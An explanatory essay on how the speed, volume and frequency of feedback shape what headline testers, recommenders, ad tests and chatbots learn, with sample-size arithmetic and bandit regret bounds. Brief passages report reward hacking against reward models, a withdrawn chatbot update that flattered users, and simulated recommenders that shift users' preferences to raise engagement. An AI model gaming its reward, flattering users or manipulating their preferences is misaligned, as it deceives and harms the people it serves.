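# How the speed and volume of feedback shape what optimizing systems learn about influencing people

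## The feedback loop between an optimizing system and its audience

Recommender systems, advertising systems and chatbots change what they do according to how people respond to them. A video site ranks a clip higher when viewers finish it, an advertising system spends more on the picture that sells, and a chatbot's developer trains the next version on the thumbs-up ratings of the last one. Feedback is a recorded response that a system uses in this way, such as a click, a rating, a purchase or a return visit the next day.

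Shopkeepers have long moved the goods that sell to the front of the shop. Software makes this kind of adjustment easy enough to do continuously. According to *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022), large technology companies run hundreds of experiments on millions of users every day. One reason is that designers are poor judges of their own ideas. More than half of the ideas companies test bring no meaningful improvement, and in some fields the failure rate reaches 90%.

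### One turn of the loop

A news app that needs a headline for an article, for example, might start with several versions, known as variants, written by journalists or a language model. The app shows each variant to some of its readers at random and records whether each reader clicks. It then changes its rule for choosing variants, usually to show those with higher click rates more often, and uses the next readers' responses to change the rule again.

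The American site Upworthy ran tens of thousands of such tests between 2013 and 2015, and *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reproduces a few. One article on gas fracking in New York had three headlines. A plain one about preserving the water supply drew 15 clicks from 2,675 views. One promising that readers could help in under five minutes drew 19 from 2,639. The third, which presented Yoko Ono as the last obstacle to catastrophe, drew 34 from 2,734. Upworthy would give the winning headline the rest of the article's traffic.

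Writing headlines and choosing among them, the two ends of this loop, now take less human work. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* describes a testing product that has offered machine-written headlines since 2024. In tests that included them in the first half of 2025, the machine-written headlines won 27% of the time and the originals 26%. smartocto's *Why newsrooms A/B test headlines* describes tests that sometimes last only a few minutes, after which the software automatically shows a clear winner to every new visitor. Both companies sell these tools, so their descriptions are better evidence of what newsrooms can buy than of how well the tools work.

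### A/B tests, bandits and regret

Upworthy used A/B tests, which assign people at random to variants and compare their responses. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the headline they see, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the headline. *A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three phases. Designers first choose the hypothesis, sample, duration and metric. They then run the test on the live system, and finally evaluate the results, which they often use to design the next test.

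While an A/B test runs, most readers see a weaker headline, so some clicks are lost. Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best variant. If the Yoko Ono headline's true click rate was the 1.24% measured in the test, showing it to all 8,048 readers would have brought about 100 clicks. The test brought 68, so its regret was about 32 clicks.

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among variants and shifts towards the better ones as responses arrive. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the name to a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payoffs. The gambler has to split the money between exploring (trying machines to learn about them) and exploiting the machine that looks best so far. Bandit algorithms are designed to keep regret low, and theorists have proved bounds on how slowly it can grow.

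Thompson sampling, one of the oldest of these algorithms, can choose which headline to show each reader. It keeps a probability distribution over each headline's click rate, starting with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. For each reader, it draws one random rate from each distribution and shows the headline with the highest draw. Each response then narrows that headline's distribution around its observed click rate. A weak headline is shown less and less often but always has some chance of being shown, so the algorithm can still recover from an unlucky start.

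Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing*, compared Thompson sampling with the existing practice on Yahoo's front page, which was to test headlines for an hour and then give all traffic to the winner. That first hour accounted for 24% of all views. Using real traffic figures and simulated clicks, they found that Thompson sampling brought 3.69% more clicks overall and cut views of weaker headlines by 72%.

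### Four quantities behind "fast feedback"

"Fast feedback" can mean any of four things. Suppose the news app's article gets 10,000 views an hour, the app receives data on each click within a minute, and it updates its traffic shares once an hour. Each quantity in the table can change independently of the others.

| Quantity | Meaning | A change in this quantity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time between showing something to a person and having the response available for learning | Click logs reach the app three hours late. It still revises hourly on 10,000 responses, but they describe the readers of three hours ago. |
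| Update frequency | How often the system changes what it does on the basis of feedback | The app revises its shares every five minutes, using the same stream of clicks. |
| Volume | Number of responses available for learning in a given period | The article moves to a busier page and gets 100,000 views an hour. |
| Information per response | How much one response tells the system about the choice it faces | The app also logs the neighbouring headlines on the screen, so a click is evidence about the ones the reader passed over. |

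Mao and colleagues varied update frequency in this way. Their algorithm updated its rule for choosing headlines only after each batch of interactions. Compared with one-minute batches, five-minute batches lost 0.06% of clicks, ten-minute batches lost 0.18%, and one-hour batches lost 1.52%. They settled on five minutes because shorter batches strained Yahoo's infrastructure for almost no gain. For a choice among a few headlines, then, fairly infrequent updates captured most of the benefit of speed.

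Each response in a click log carries little information, even though the log looks rich. Upworthy's average click rate was 1.52%. Because nearly every reader responds the same way, by not clicking, one response can carry at most about 0.11 bits of information, whereas a question that split readers evenly could yield a full bit. A click also doesn't directly show what the same reader would have done with another headline. Slivkins contrasts this with a shop, where a sale at one price implies a sale at any lower price, and with an investor, who sees how every stock performed, including those not bought.

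More informative responses usually take longer to arrive. For example, smartocto counts a "loyalty click" only once the reader has stayed for more than ten seconds, and a reader may not decide whether to renew a subscription until a year later.

### Proxies and reward models

Publishers want satisfied readers, but they count clicks because clicks are easy to count. Clicks are a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. The same inference would be fine if the bowl had held salad.

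In one formal model of platform use, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self continues to the next one with some probability; otherwise the reflective self decides whether staying is worthwhile. Sessions can grow longer because the content has become more valuable or because the impulsive self is making more of the decisions, and the platform cannot tell which from session length alone. So a platform that sincerely aims at its users' welfare can still harm them by maximizing engagement.

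A system can also learn to predict the proxy. A reward model is trained on people's past responses to predict how they would respond to new output. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the usual reason for using one: careful human judgements of helpfulness are expensive, so developers train a model to predict them and optimize its score. A model can similarly be trained to predict which headlines people will click. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) tested a language model with eight billion parameters on pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click rates. It picked the headline with more clicks 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After training on Upworthy's click records, it was right 86.5% of the time. The trained model picked the best headline from sets of about four in 46% of cases.

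A reward model's predictions are far from perfect, but they let a system discard weak variants before anyone sees them. Ye and colleagues feed such predictions to a bandit algorithm as if they were data from earlier readers, so a predicted click rate of 1% might count as 10 clicks from 1,000 readers. Real responses then correct the prediction. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) uses two scoring models to steer a language model as it writes, one rewarding engaging features and the other penalizing clickbait.

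### Optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how far a system's choices are pushed towards whatever raises its measured score. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring the result by the share of all possible outcomes that would rank at least as high as the one achieved. Each halving of that share adds one bit, so an outcome in the top millionth represents about 20 bits.

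OpenAI uses a related measure, the KL divergence, for a system that picks the highest-scoring of n random candidates. It measures how far selection has moved the output from what the system would have produced without it. It equals ln n − (n − 1)/n in natural units, or 0.9 bits for the best of 4 candidates, 4.6 bits for the best of 64 and 14.4 bits for the best of 60,000. OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards higher scores, typically reached about 14.4 bits on tasks such as summarization before the true objective began to fall.

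The pressure on the news app's headlines depends on how many variants it compares, how precisely it compares them and how many rounds it runs. Suppose true click rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and measured rates correlate with true ones at r. The winner among n headlines then beats the average headline by r × c × σ on average, where c is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The value of c is 1.03 for 4 headlines and 2.16 for 40, so the returns from adding variants diminish quickly. More precise comparisons raise r, which approaches 1 as each headline gets more views. In the fracking test, the difference between 19 clicks and 15 could easily have been due to chance.

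An app can gain more by testing headlines in successive rounds than all at once. If it writes four new headlines each round as variations on the previous winner, with the same spread around it, ten rounds gain 10.3 × r × σ, compared with 2.16 × r × σ for one round of forty with the same number of views per headline. This assumption is generous, since real improvements run out. Still, it shows why rewriting headlines matters more than moving traffic among them. An app that only moves traffic among four fixed headlines can never do better than the best of the four, however often it updates. Delay also matters, because each round has to wait for the responses to the one before.

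Whether more optimization pressure helps depends on the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models stronger pressure as keeping a smaller top fraction of candidates, ranked by proxy score. Selection keeps helping if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the proxy's error. If extreme errors are more common, selection stops helping, and if they are more common still, it does harm. A headline that wins by promising something the article lacks is an example of an extreme error.

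Engineers see the same effect when they optimize against reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found it in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. Raising the measured reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. A public case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

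### Three things a system can learn about people

First, an optimizing system can learn what people already want. A news app may detect that a reader in Albany opens every article about drinking water, and place the next one where she will see it.

An optimizing system can also learn which presentation gets a response. Upworthy's headline tests measured the effect of presentation almost in isolation, because readers saw the headline before the article, so the text behind it could not affect the click. The Yoko Ono headline did better even though the article was the same and random assignment gave each headline readers with the same mix of interests.

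Finally, a system can learn to cause preference shifts, which are changes in what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. A recommender that optimizes engagement over a long period therefore has an incentive to move people towards those preferences, and ordinary engagement metrics don't penalize it for doing so. In their simulation, a reinforcement learning recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point. One that optimized only for the next click did the same, though less strongly. A system can therefore shift preferences without having learned to, and a ban on long-term optimization would not prevent every shift. This evidence comes from simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues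 wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence of this kind occurs in practice.

Some shifts in preferences are welcome. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people often consent to having their tastes changed, as a listener might when asking a music service for an introduction to jazz. Feedback can also benefit the people who give it. Slivkins notes that bandit algorithms were originally meant for designing ethical medical trials, which would yield useful data while exposing as few patients as possible to the worse treatment.

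A click log does not show which of the three a system has learned. If the Albany reader clicks on more stories about poisoned water this month than last, she may have had the interest all along, the headlines may have improved, or a month of such stories may have made her more anxious. But the three leave different evidence. A headline's effect appears within seconds and can be measured from single responses by thousands of strangers, while a changed preference appears only in the same person's later behaviour, perhaps weeks afterwards. The question is which kind of learning becomes easier when feedback arrives sooner, when systems act on it more often, or when there is more of it.

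## How the number of responses determines which effects can be found

Suppose two headlines each get 1,000 readers, and 50 people click on one and 55 on the other. The second headline may be better, or the difference may be luck. If each had a million readers and the click rates were still 5% and 5.5%, luck would be a very poor explanation. The number of responses therefore limits what a system can learn from them, however quickly they arrive.

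### How many people a test needs

Statisticians have a simple rule for the size of an A/B test, and *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) derives it as follows. Let s² be the variance of one person's response. For a click, which either happens or doesn't, s² = p(1 − p), where p is the click rate. If each of two variants gets n people, the measured difference between them has a standard error of s√(2/n).

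By convention, testers call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d, which they call 80% power. Measured differences scatter around d in a bell curve, and 80% of the curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So d must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving d = 2.8 × s√(2/n) for n gives 15.7 × s²/d², which testers round up:

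n ≈ 16 × s² / d² people per variant.

At a click rate of 5%, s² is 0.0475. A 5% relative improvement, from 5% to 5.25%, is a difference of 0.0025, so a test needs about 122,000 people per variant to detect it reliably. A 1% relative improvement needs about 3 million. The rule divides by the square of the effect, so a site with a thousand times as many readers can detect effects about 32 times smaller. Upworthy's headline tests, with roughly 2,700 views per headline and an average click rate of 1.52%, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 percentage points or more.

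Most of the improvements left to find in a mature product are small. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, report that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search ranking raised bookings per visitor by a total of 6% over a year and a half, and that the average successful experiment added 0.3%. At a base rate of 5%, detecting a 0.3% relative change would take about 34 million people per variant. A small competitor could test the same ideas and be unable to tell which ones worked.

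Rare outcomes need more people too. For a 5% relative change, the rule becomes 6,400 × (1 − p)/p people per variant, where p is the share who respond. That is 6,400 people if half respond, but nearly 1.3 million if one in 200 does, as might happen with subscription cancellations in a given month. An app with a fixed audience can therefore detect small effects on clicks long before it can detect equally small effects on cancellations.

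The same arithmetic applies to each group of readers separately. An app that tests which headline works best for each of 50 kinds of reader needs about 50 times the audience. One person almost never produces enough clicks to measure a small effect on that person alone, so large volumes of feedback mostly reveal small average effects on many people. Someone who saw 100 headlines a day for a year would produce 36,500 responses, well short of what the 5% example requires for even one variant.

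The best-known example is a Facebook study that Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones, while control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. People who had seen fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. People who had seen fewer negative posts used more positive words and fewer negative ones.

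The larger of these effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. By the rule, detecting an effect of that size takes 16/0.02² = 40,000 people per group, and Facebook had about 155,000. A laboratory experiment with 100 people per group can reliably detect only effects of at least 0.4 standard deviations, which are 20 times larger. Facebook could measure a change of one word in a thousand within a week, though no user could have noticed it. The study is modest evidence about influence because it only counted words. What people write may differ from how they feel, and someone might drop a cheerful phrase just to match the tone of the feed. The study also caused an outcry because users had not knowingly agreed to take part, and the journal later published an expression of concern.

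### The gain from picking the best variant

The sample-size rule applies to establishing that an effect exists. A system that only has to choose between variants can do so with much less evidence.

Suppose an app shows each of k headlines to n people. As before, σ is the spread of the true click rates and c is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. Each measured rate has a random error with variance e² = s²/n, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(σ² + e²). The highest measured rate is on average c × √(σ² + e²) above the mean.

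Part of that lead is luck. When both the true rates and the errors follow bell curves, the real part is on average σ²/(σ² + e²) of the whole, which is the share of the measured variance that comes from true differences. Multiplying the two expressions gives the winner's expected true lead:

gain = σ × r × c, where r = σ/√(σ² + e²).

The reliability r, the correlation between measured and true rates, therefore depends on volume through e².

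In this example, 20 headlines have an average click rate of 5% and a true spread of 0.25 percentage points. For 20 draws, c is 1.87. The leads and errors below are in percentage points.

| People per headline | Standard error of each rate | Reliability r | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
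| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The first tenfold increase in volume adds 0.19 points and the second adds 0.10. Any further increase could add at most 0.02 more, because the app already picks the best headline, or one nearly as good, almost every time. The winner's measured lead shrinks as volume grows. With 1,000 people per headline, it is more than eight times the true lead.

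The spread in this example, 0.25 points, is the same size as the effect that took 122,000 people per variant to establish. Yet testing each headline on 10,000 people captures three quarters of the possible gain. An analyst often couldn't say with confidence from that data that the winner beat the runner-up, but choosing the winner would still benefit the app. I think this is the most important difference between science and optimization here.

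It also means a limit on responses would have to be strict to matter much. Going from 100,000 people per headline to 10,000 removes nine tenths of the data but only about a fifth of the gain.

Testing more headlines raises the ceiling, c × σ. With perfect measurement, the best of 20 headlines would lead the average by 0.47 points, the best of 200 by 0.69 and the best of 2,000 by 0.86. But the headlines have to share the app's readers. With 2 million readers in all, testing 20 headlines on 100,000 readers each yields 0.45 points, and testing 200 on 10,000 each yields 0.52. Testing 2,000 yields only 0.29, because 1,000 readers per headline are too few to reliably distinguish good headlines from lucky ones. With 20 million readers, 2,000 headlines would yield 0.65. Language models can write 2,000 headlines cheaply, but to benefit from them an app needs a large audience or good predictions of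 how readers would respond.

### Testing at the scale of platforms

The largest companies have large audiences and test many variants on them. Thirteen organizations that met at a 2018 summit on online experiments had together tested more than 100,000 treatments in a year. Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential*. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Experimentation Platform*, an earlier description of Microsoft's system, put the number at just over 10,000. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites a post by Meta's analysts about improving the precision of "hundreds of thousands of experiments".

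Advertisers also run their own tests on these platforms. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) draws on 181,890 of these tests. The platform's targeting may show each ad to the people most likely to respond to it, so the two ads reach different audiences, a problem known as divergent delivery. The advertiser then learns which combination of ad and audience did better, but can't tell how much of the difference came from the ad.

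The best-of-k calculation assumed that true effects follow a bell curve. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) uses this convenient assumption to derive an exact formula for the value of an experiment. Real effects can be much more uneven. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) examined about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing and found extremely fat tails, meaning that a few ideas had far larger effects than a bell curve would predict. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, cites this work as finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's historical gains.

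Fat tails change how a company should divide its users among tests. If effects follow a bell curve, a very small test is nearly worthless because its result is too noisy to change anyone's decision, so the company should run a few large tests. If most of the gains come from rare, huge successes, even a small test will reveal them, so the company does better by trying many ideas on fewer people each. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues prove that the dividing line is whether the distribution of effects has a finite third moment (roughly, whether the average of the cubed effects settles down as the company tests more ideas). Bing's distribution was well on the fat-tailed side of that line, since even its variance appeared to be infinite.

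They concluded that Bing's tests, which averaged about 20 million users, were larger than they needed to be. Bing could run 20% more tests just by dropping the reviews that screened out ideas beforehand. Even these smaller tests would be large, since the same traffic would still give each one nearly 17 million users.

*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), a later overview by four of the same researchers, shows that few of these tests detect an effect. In a distribution close to the one they fitted to Bing, a typical idea changes the key metric by a few thousandths of a percent. The standard error of a test with 20 million users is about 0.022%, several times larger. So even Bing's tests cannot detect the effect of a typical idea, and they mainly serve to find ideas with unusually large effects. The overview also cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook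 and eBay.

A system choosing among variants gains more from trying additional ones when their effects have fat tails. Under a bell curve, going from 20 variants to 40 raises the expected effect of the best one by about 16%. With tails like Bing's, each doubling eventually raises it by about 70%. These gains have a limit, because a headline can't get more clicks than it has readers. Bing's ideas were also changes to a search engine, so headlines or chatbot replies may well have thinner tails.

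### False winners

Most tested ideas fail, so an apparent winner is more likely to be false than the 5% threshold suggests. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer collected success rates of 33% at Microsoft, 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% in Airbnb's search team. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are real improvements. With 80% power, it detects 80 of them. Of the 900 useless ideas, 2.5% will look significantly better by chance, which adds about 22 false winners. So 22% of its winners are false. If the company has too few users and its power is only 20%, it detects 20 real improvements but still gets about 22 false winners, so more than half of its winners are false.

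Small tests also exaggerate effects. In 2023 a marketing journal published an experiment with 919 visits in which rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised the click rate by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated it on three large websites with over 7 million users in total and found a pooled improvement of 0.21%, which chance could explain. They calculated that the original test would have needed more than 500,000 users per variant to detect even a 2% relative improvement.

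The harm from a false winner depends on what the company does with it. If two headlines are equally good, wrongly declaring one the winner does no harm. The 2019 overview calculates when a company should adopt a change, assuming effects like Bing's. If the change costs nothing to implement, the company should adopt it even when the measured gain is only 0.47 standard errors, far below the usual threshold. If implementing it costs as much as a 0.01% gain is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors. A false winner does much more harm to someone trying to learn a general lesson, such as whether rounded buttons work, than to a system that will run another test tomorrow.

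False winners can also distort what people choose to test. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) models a company that gives product teams credit for the measured effects of their launches. A team can then do well by running many imprecise tests and taking credit for the lucky results. In the model, as the cost of testing falls towards zero, teams run as many tests as they can on ideas with hardly any potential. Kessler suggests that automation and AI could push companies in this direction.

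The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average in proportion to its noise, as in the headline example, where this correction turned measured leads into true ones. With 1,000 people per headline, it would reduce a measured lead of 1.37 points to 0.16. One part of Amazon adopted this kind of scoring in 2024. Comparing five-month periods before and after the change, Kessler found about 15% fewer tests and standard errors more than 30% smaller. Launches fell by over half, yet the estimated value of testing rose by about 60%. Amazon changed its launch criteria at the same time, so the new scoring may not account for all of the improvement, but a part of the company that kept the old scoring showed no similar improvement.

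Kessler's advice to run fewer, more precise tests seems to contradict the advice to Bing, but the two analyses start from different assumptions. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues assume fat tails and a company that already discounts noisy results correctly, while Kessler assumes a bell curve and teams that profit from noise. Running many small tests is a good strategy only for a company that discounts noisy results.

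### What campaigns learned from 617 advertisements

Political campaigns use the same methods to change votes. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses an archive of 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 video ads, all supporting Democrats or attacking Republicans, on over 500,000 people. The archive includes every qualifying experiment, so campaigns could not withhold their failures or their best results. Several of the researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, though the academic researchers analysed the data independently.

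Swayable ran each experiment in an online survey. It randomly assigned people to watch either one of the campaign's ads or an unrelated public service announcement, such as one about texting while driving, and then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The results below are in percentage points. The spread is the estimated standard deviation of the ads' true effects, excluding variation from sampling error. The article's text gave the 2018 spread as 1.5 points, but the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* correct it to 1.4.

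| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Spread of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Across the archive, the spread in the ads' effects was about half the average effect. By the best-of-k formula, a campaign that made five ads and measured them perfectly could expect the best to be about 59% more persuasive than the average one. But the estimates of spread are uncertain. For the 2020 races below presidential level, the confidence interval runs from zero to 0.85 points, so those ads may have differed very little.

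Campaigns would not need to test ads if they could predict which ones would be most persuasive. Research assistants rated the ads on features that scholars and consultants consider important, including tone, emotion, the messenger and the use of facts. Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether these features predicted persuasiveness in each set of elections. They found one consistent result out of a possible 39. "Pushier" ads did more to improve opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but they didn't reliably win more votes.

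According to the corrected figures in the errata, the main features together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice. The upper figure isn't trivial, but features that predicted success in one year often failed in the next. Jung and An found that a language model trained on Upworthy's records did much better at predicting clicks, so a list of hand-rated features may miss some patterns. But the model could learn from thousands of past tests of the same kind of headline, while a campaign faces new opponents and events every time.

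Hewitt and colleagues also simulated how much a Senate campaign should spend on testing. They assumed that an average ad wins one vote per $200 of airtime, that producing an ad costs $15,000 and that each survey respondent costs $2.50. The best choice was to put about 10–13% of the media budget into making and testing ads if ads varied in effectiveness as much as the researchers had measured, and nothing if all ads were nearly equal.

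Testing helped rich campaigns most. A campaign with $1 million gained 1,581 votes from testing, on top of the 5,000 it would have gained without it. One with $5 million gained 15,197 on top of 25,000. The larger campaign could afford to test more ads on more respondents, and it could then show the winning ad to more people. Campaigns seem to have recognized the benefit, since Swayable tested ads in 6 of 30 toss-up House races in 2018 and in 20 of 36 in 2022.

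Hewitt and colleagues estimate that ads' effects in surveys are about 100 times their effects in the field, or 1.51 points against 0.015 in the 2020 races below presidential level. People in a survey watch the whole ad and answer questions straight away, while television viewers may ignore it, and any effect on them has time to fade before election day. The simulation accounts for this difference by starting from the cost of a vote in real campaigns.

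By the sample-size rule, detecting an effect of 0.015 points on actual votes would take about 178 million people per group, more than voted in the 2020 presidential election. A campaign therefore has to choose its ads by a proxy, such as survey responses. The choice will still be good if the ads that do best in surveys also do best on television, even if every effect is a hundred times smaller there. Some evidence suggests that they do, since messages that persuade best in surveys also tend to do best at changing behaviour, and ads that did well in one survey tended to do well again six months later. But as far as Hewitt and colleagues know, nobody has tested whether survey rankings of ads carry over to votes.

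## Delay and update frequency in bandit theory

Sample-size rules treat a test as a single step, in which a system collects responses and then chooses. Most optimizing systems keep choosing while responses come in. Some responses arrive late, and many systems can update their rule for choosing only periodically. Bandit theory measures how much reward a learner loses to delayed responses and how much it loses to infrequent updates.

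### Successive elimination with and without delay

In the standard model, a learner chooses among K variants T times, one after another. In the news app, each choice is which headline to show one reader. Each variant has an average reward that the learner doesn't know. A variant's gap, Δ, is the best variant's average reward minus its own. Regret is the sum, over all variants, of the gap times the number of readers who saw that variant.

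Successive elimination keeps regret low by dropping bad variants early. The algorithm shows every remaining headline equally often, compares their click rates, and drops any headline that trails the leader by more than luck could plausibly explain. It repeats this until one headline is left. In *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020), the algorithm drops a variant when it trails by √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) after n views of each, with δ so small that the best variant is almost never dropped. That margin is safe for any reward between 0 and 1. Clicks vary less than such rewards can, so a margin of four standard errors is enough for an example.

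Suppose three headlines have true click rates of 6%, 5% and 3%. Without delay, the 3% headline typically falls four standard errors behind the leader once each has about 1,500 views, and the 5% headline does so at about 16,600 views each. Now suppose each response reaches the app only after another 3,000 readers have arrived, which takes 18 minutes at 10,000 readers an hour. The app needs the same evidence, but it keeps showing the weak headlines while it waits. The 3% headline is shown to a third of the 3,000 readers who arrive during its wait. The 5% headline is shown to half of the 3,000 who arrive during its own wait, because only two headlines remain by then.

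| True click rate | Views without delay | Clicks lost | Views with delay | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16,600 | 166 | 18,100 | 181 |
| 3% | 1,500 | 45 | 2,500 | 75 |
| Total | | 211 | | 256 |

The delay causes a one-time loss of 45 clicks, whether the article has 100,000 readers or 100 million.

A slightly weak headline causes a larger total loss than a terrible one. Halving the gap Δ between a headline and the best one quadruples the number of views needed to detect the difference but only halves the loss per view, so the total loss doubles. This is why regret bounds for problems like this one contain terms of the form (log T)/Δ.

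### Delay when rewards are stable and when they are not

The example assumed that each headline's click rate stays the same throughout, which theorists call a stochastic problem. In an adversarial problem, they assume nothing about the rewards, which may change from one reader to the next in whatever way is worst for the learner. They compare the learner with the single headline that did best over the whole period.

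Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay affects the two kinds of problem differently. Let G be the largest number of responses that the learner is waiting for at any one time, on average. In stochastic problems,

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + the sum of Δ × G over all variants,

where G counts only the missing responses to the variant in question. In adversarial problems, if f(T) bounds an algorithm's regret without delay, then

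regret with delay ≤ (G + 1) × f(T/(G + 1)).

For most algorithms, f grows in proportion to √T, so the second bound becomes √(G + 1) × f(T). Delay therefore adds a fixed amount to regret in the first case and multiplies total regret in the second.

The stochastic result holds because a stable click rate makes old and new responses equally informative, so their order doesn't matter. Joulani and colleagues use this by storing the responses to each headline in a queue and running an ordinary algorithm, designed for feedback without delay, on the queues. When the algorithm selects headline B, it receives the next stored response to B. If that queue is empty, the system shows B to real readers until a response comes in. The algorithm therefore runs as if there were no delay, and the only extra loss comes from showing B while its queue is empty.

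This reordering fails when rewards can change, because each response then describes only the moment it came from. For adversarial problems, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm and give each new reader to a copy that isn't waiting for a response. If responses take nine readers to arrive, ten copies each serve every tenth reader. Each copy gets its response before its next reader, but learns from only a tenth of the responses. Each has regret of about √(T/10), so the ten together have regret of about √10 × √T.

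Joulani and colleagues bounded adversarial regret by √((d + 1)KT) for a constant delay of d choices and K variants, but could not prove that this was the best possible result for bandits. In *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016), Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues showed that the best achievable regret is about √((d + K)T), which adds the delay to the number of variants instead of multiplying them.

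*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds that match the known limits for both adversarial and stochastic problems, apart from logarithmic factors. In adversarial problems, regret is about √(KT) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. In stochastic problems, delay adds roughly the average gap times the largest number of responses missing at any one time. That formula gives 40 clicks for the three headlines, close to the 45 in the table. Delay therefore adds a term in both cases, but only the adversarial term keeps growing as the learner makes more choices.

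At the scale of a platform, delay adds much more regret in adversarial problems than in stochastic ones. Suppose a learner makes 100 million choices and each response arrives 10,000 choices late. Ignoring constants and the number of variants, adversarial regret without delay is about √T, or 10,000. The delay adds √(10,000 × 100 million), or 1 million. In a stochastic problem with an average gap of one percentage point, the same delay adds about 100 clicks of regret.

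A designer doesn't need to know in advance which kind of problem the system faces. The algorithm of Schlisselberg and colleagues starts with successive elimination but still occasionally shows dropped variants. If a dropped variant starts doing much better than before, the algorithm switches to a method built for adversarial rewards.

Real systems often predict responses from features of a variant, such as its length or tone, instead of estimating each variant separately. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) extends the stochastic result to the simplest such models, in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features. Delay again adds a single term, which doesn't grow with the number of features.

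### How many updates a learner needs

A system may receive each response immediately but change its rule only occasionally. In a batched bandit problem, the learner divides its T choices into M batches and can revise its rule only between them. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) took the idea from clinical trials, in which doctors treat a whole group of patients before deciding what to try on the next group. Trials often have three batches: a pilot, a full trial and general use.

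With two batches, the learner tries its variants on the first t people and then uses the best-performing one for everyone else. Exploring during the second batch would be pointless, because the learner could never use the results.

A longer first batch adds more regret while it runs but reduces the regret from committing to the wrong variant afterward. If one variant is terrible, a first batch of t people adds about t to the regret. If two variants are nearly equal, t people are too few to reveal a gap smaller than about 1/√t, and committing to the worse one adds about T/√t. These two amounts are equal when t = T^(2/3), so the worst-case regret is about T^(2/3).

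Additional batches allow a more gradual approach. A short first batch removes the terrible variants, and longer ones separate those that are close. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, proved that with M batches the minimax regret, meaning the lowest regret that any method can guarantee in the hardest case, is about

√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

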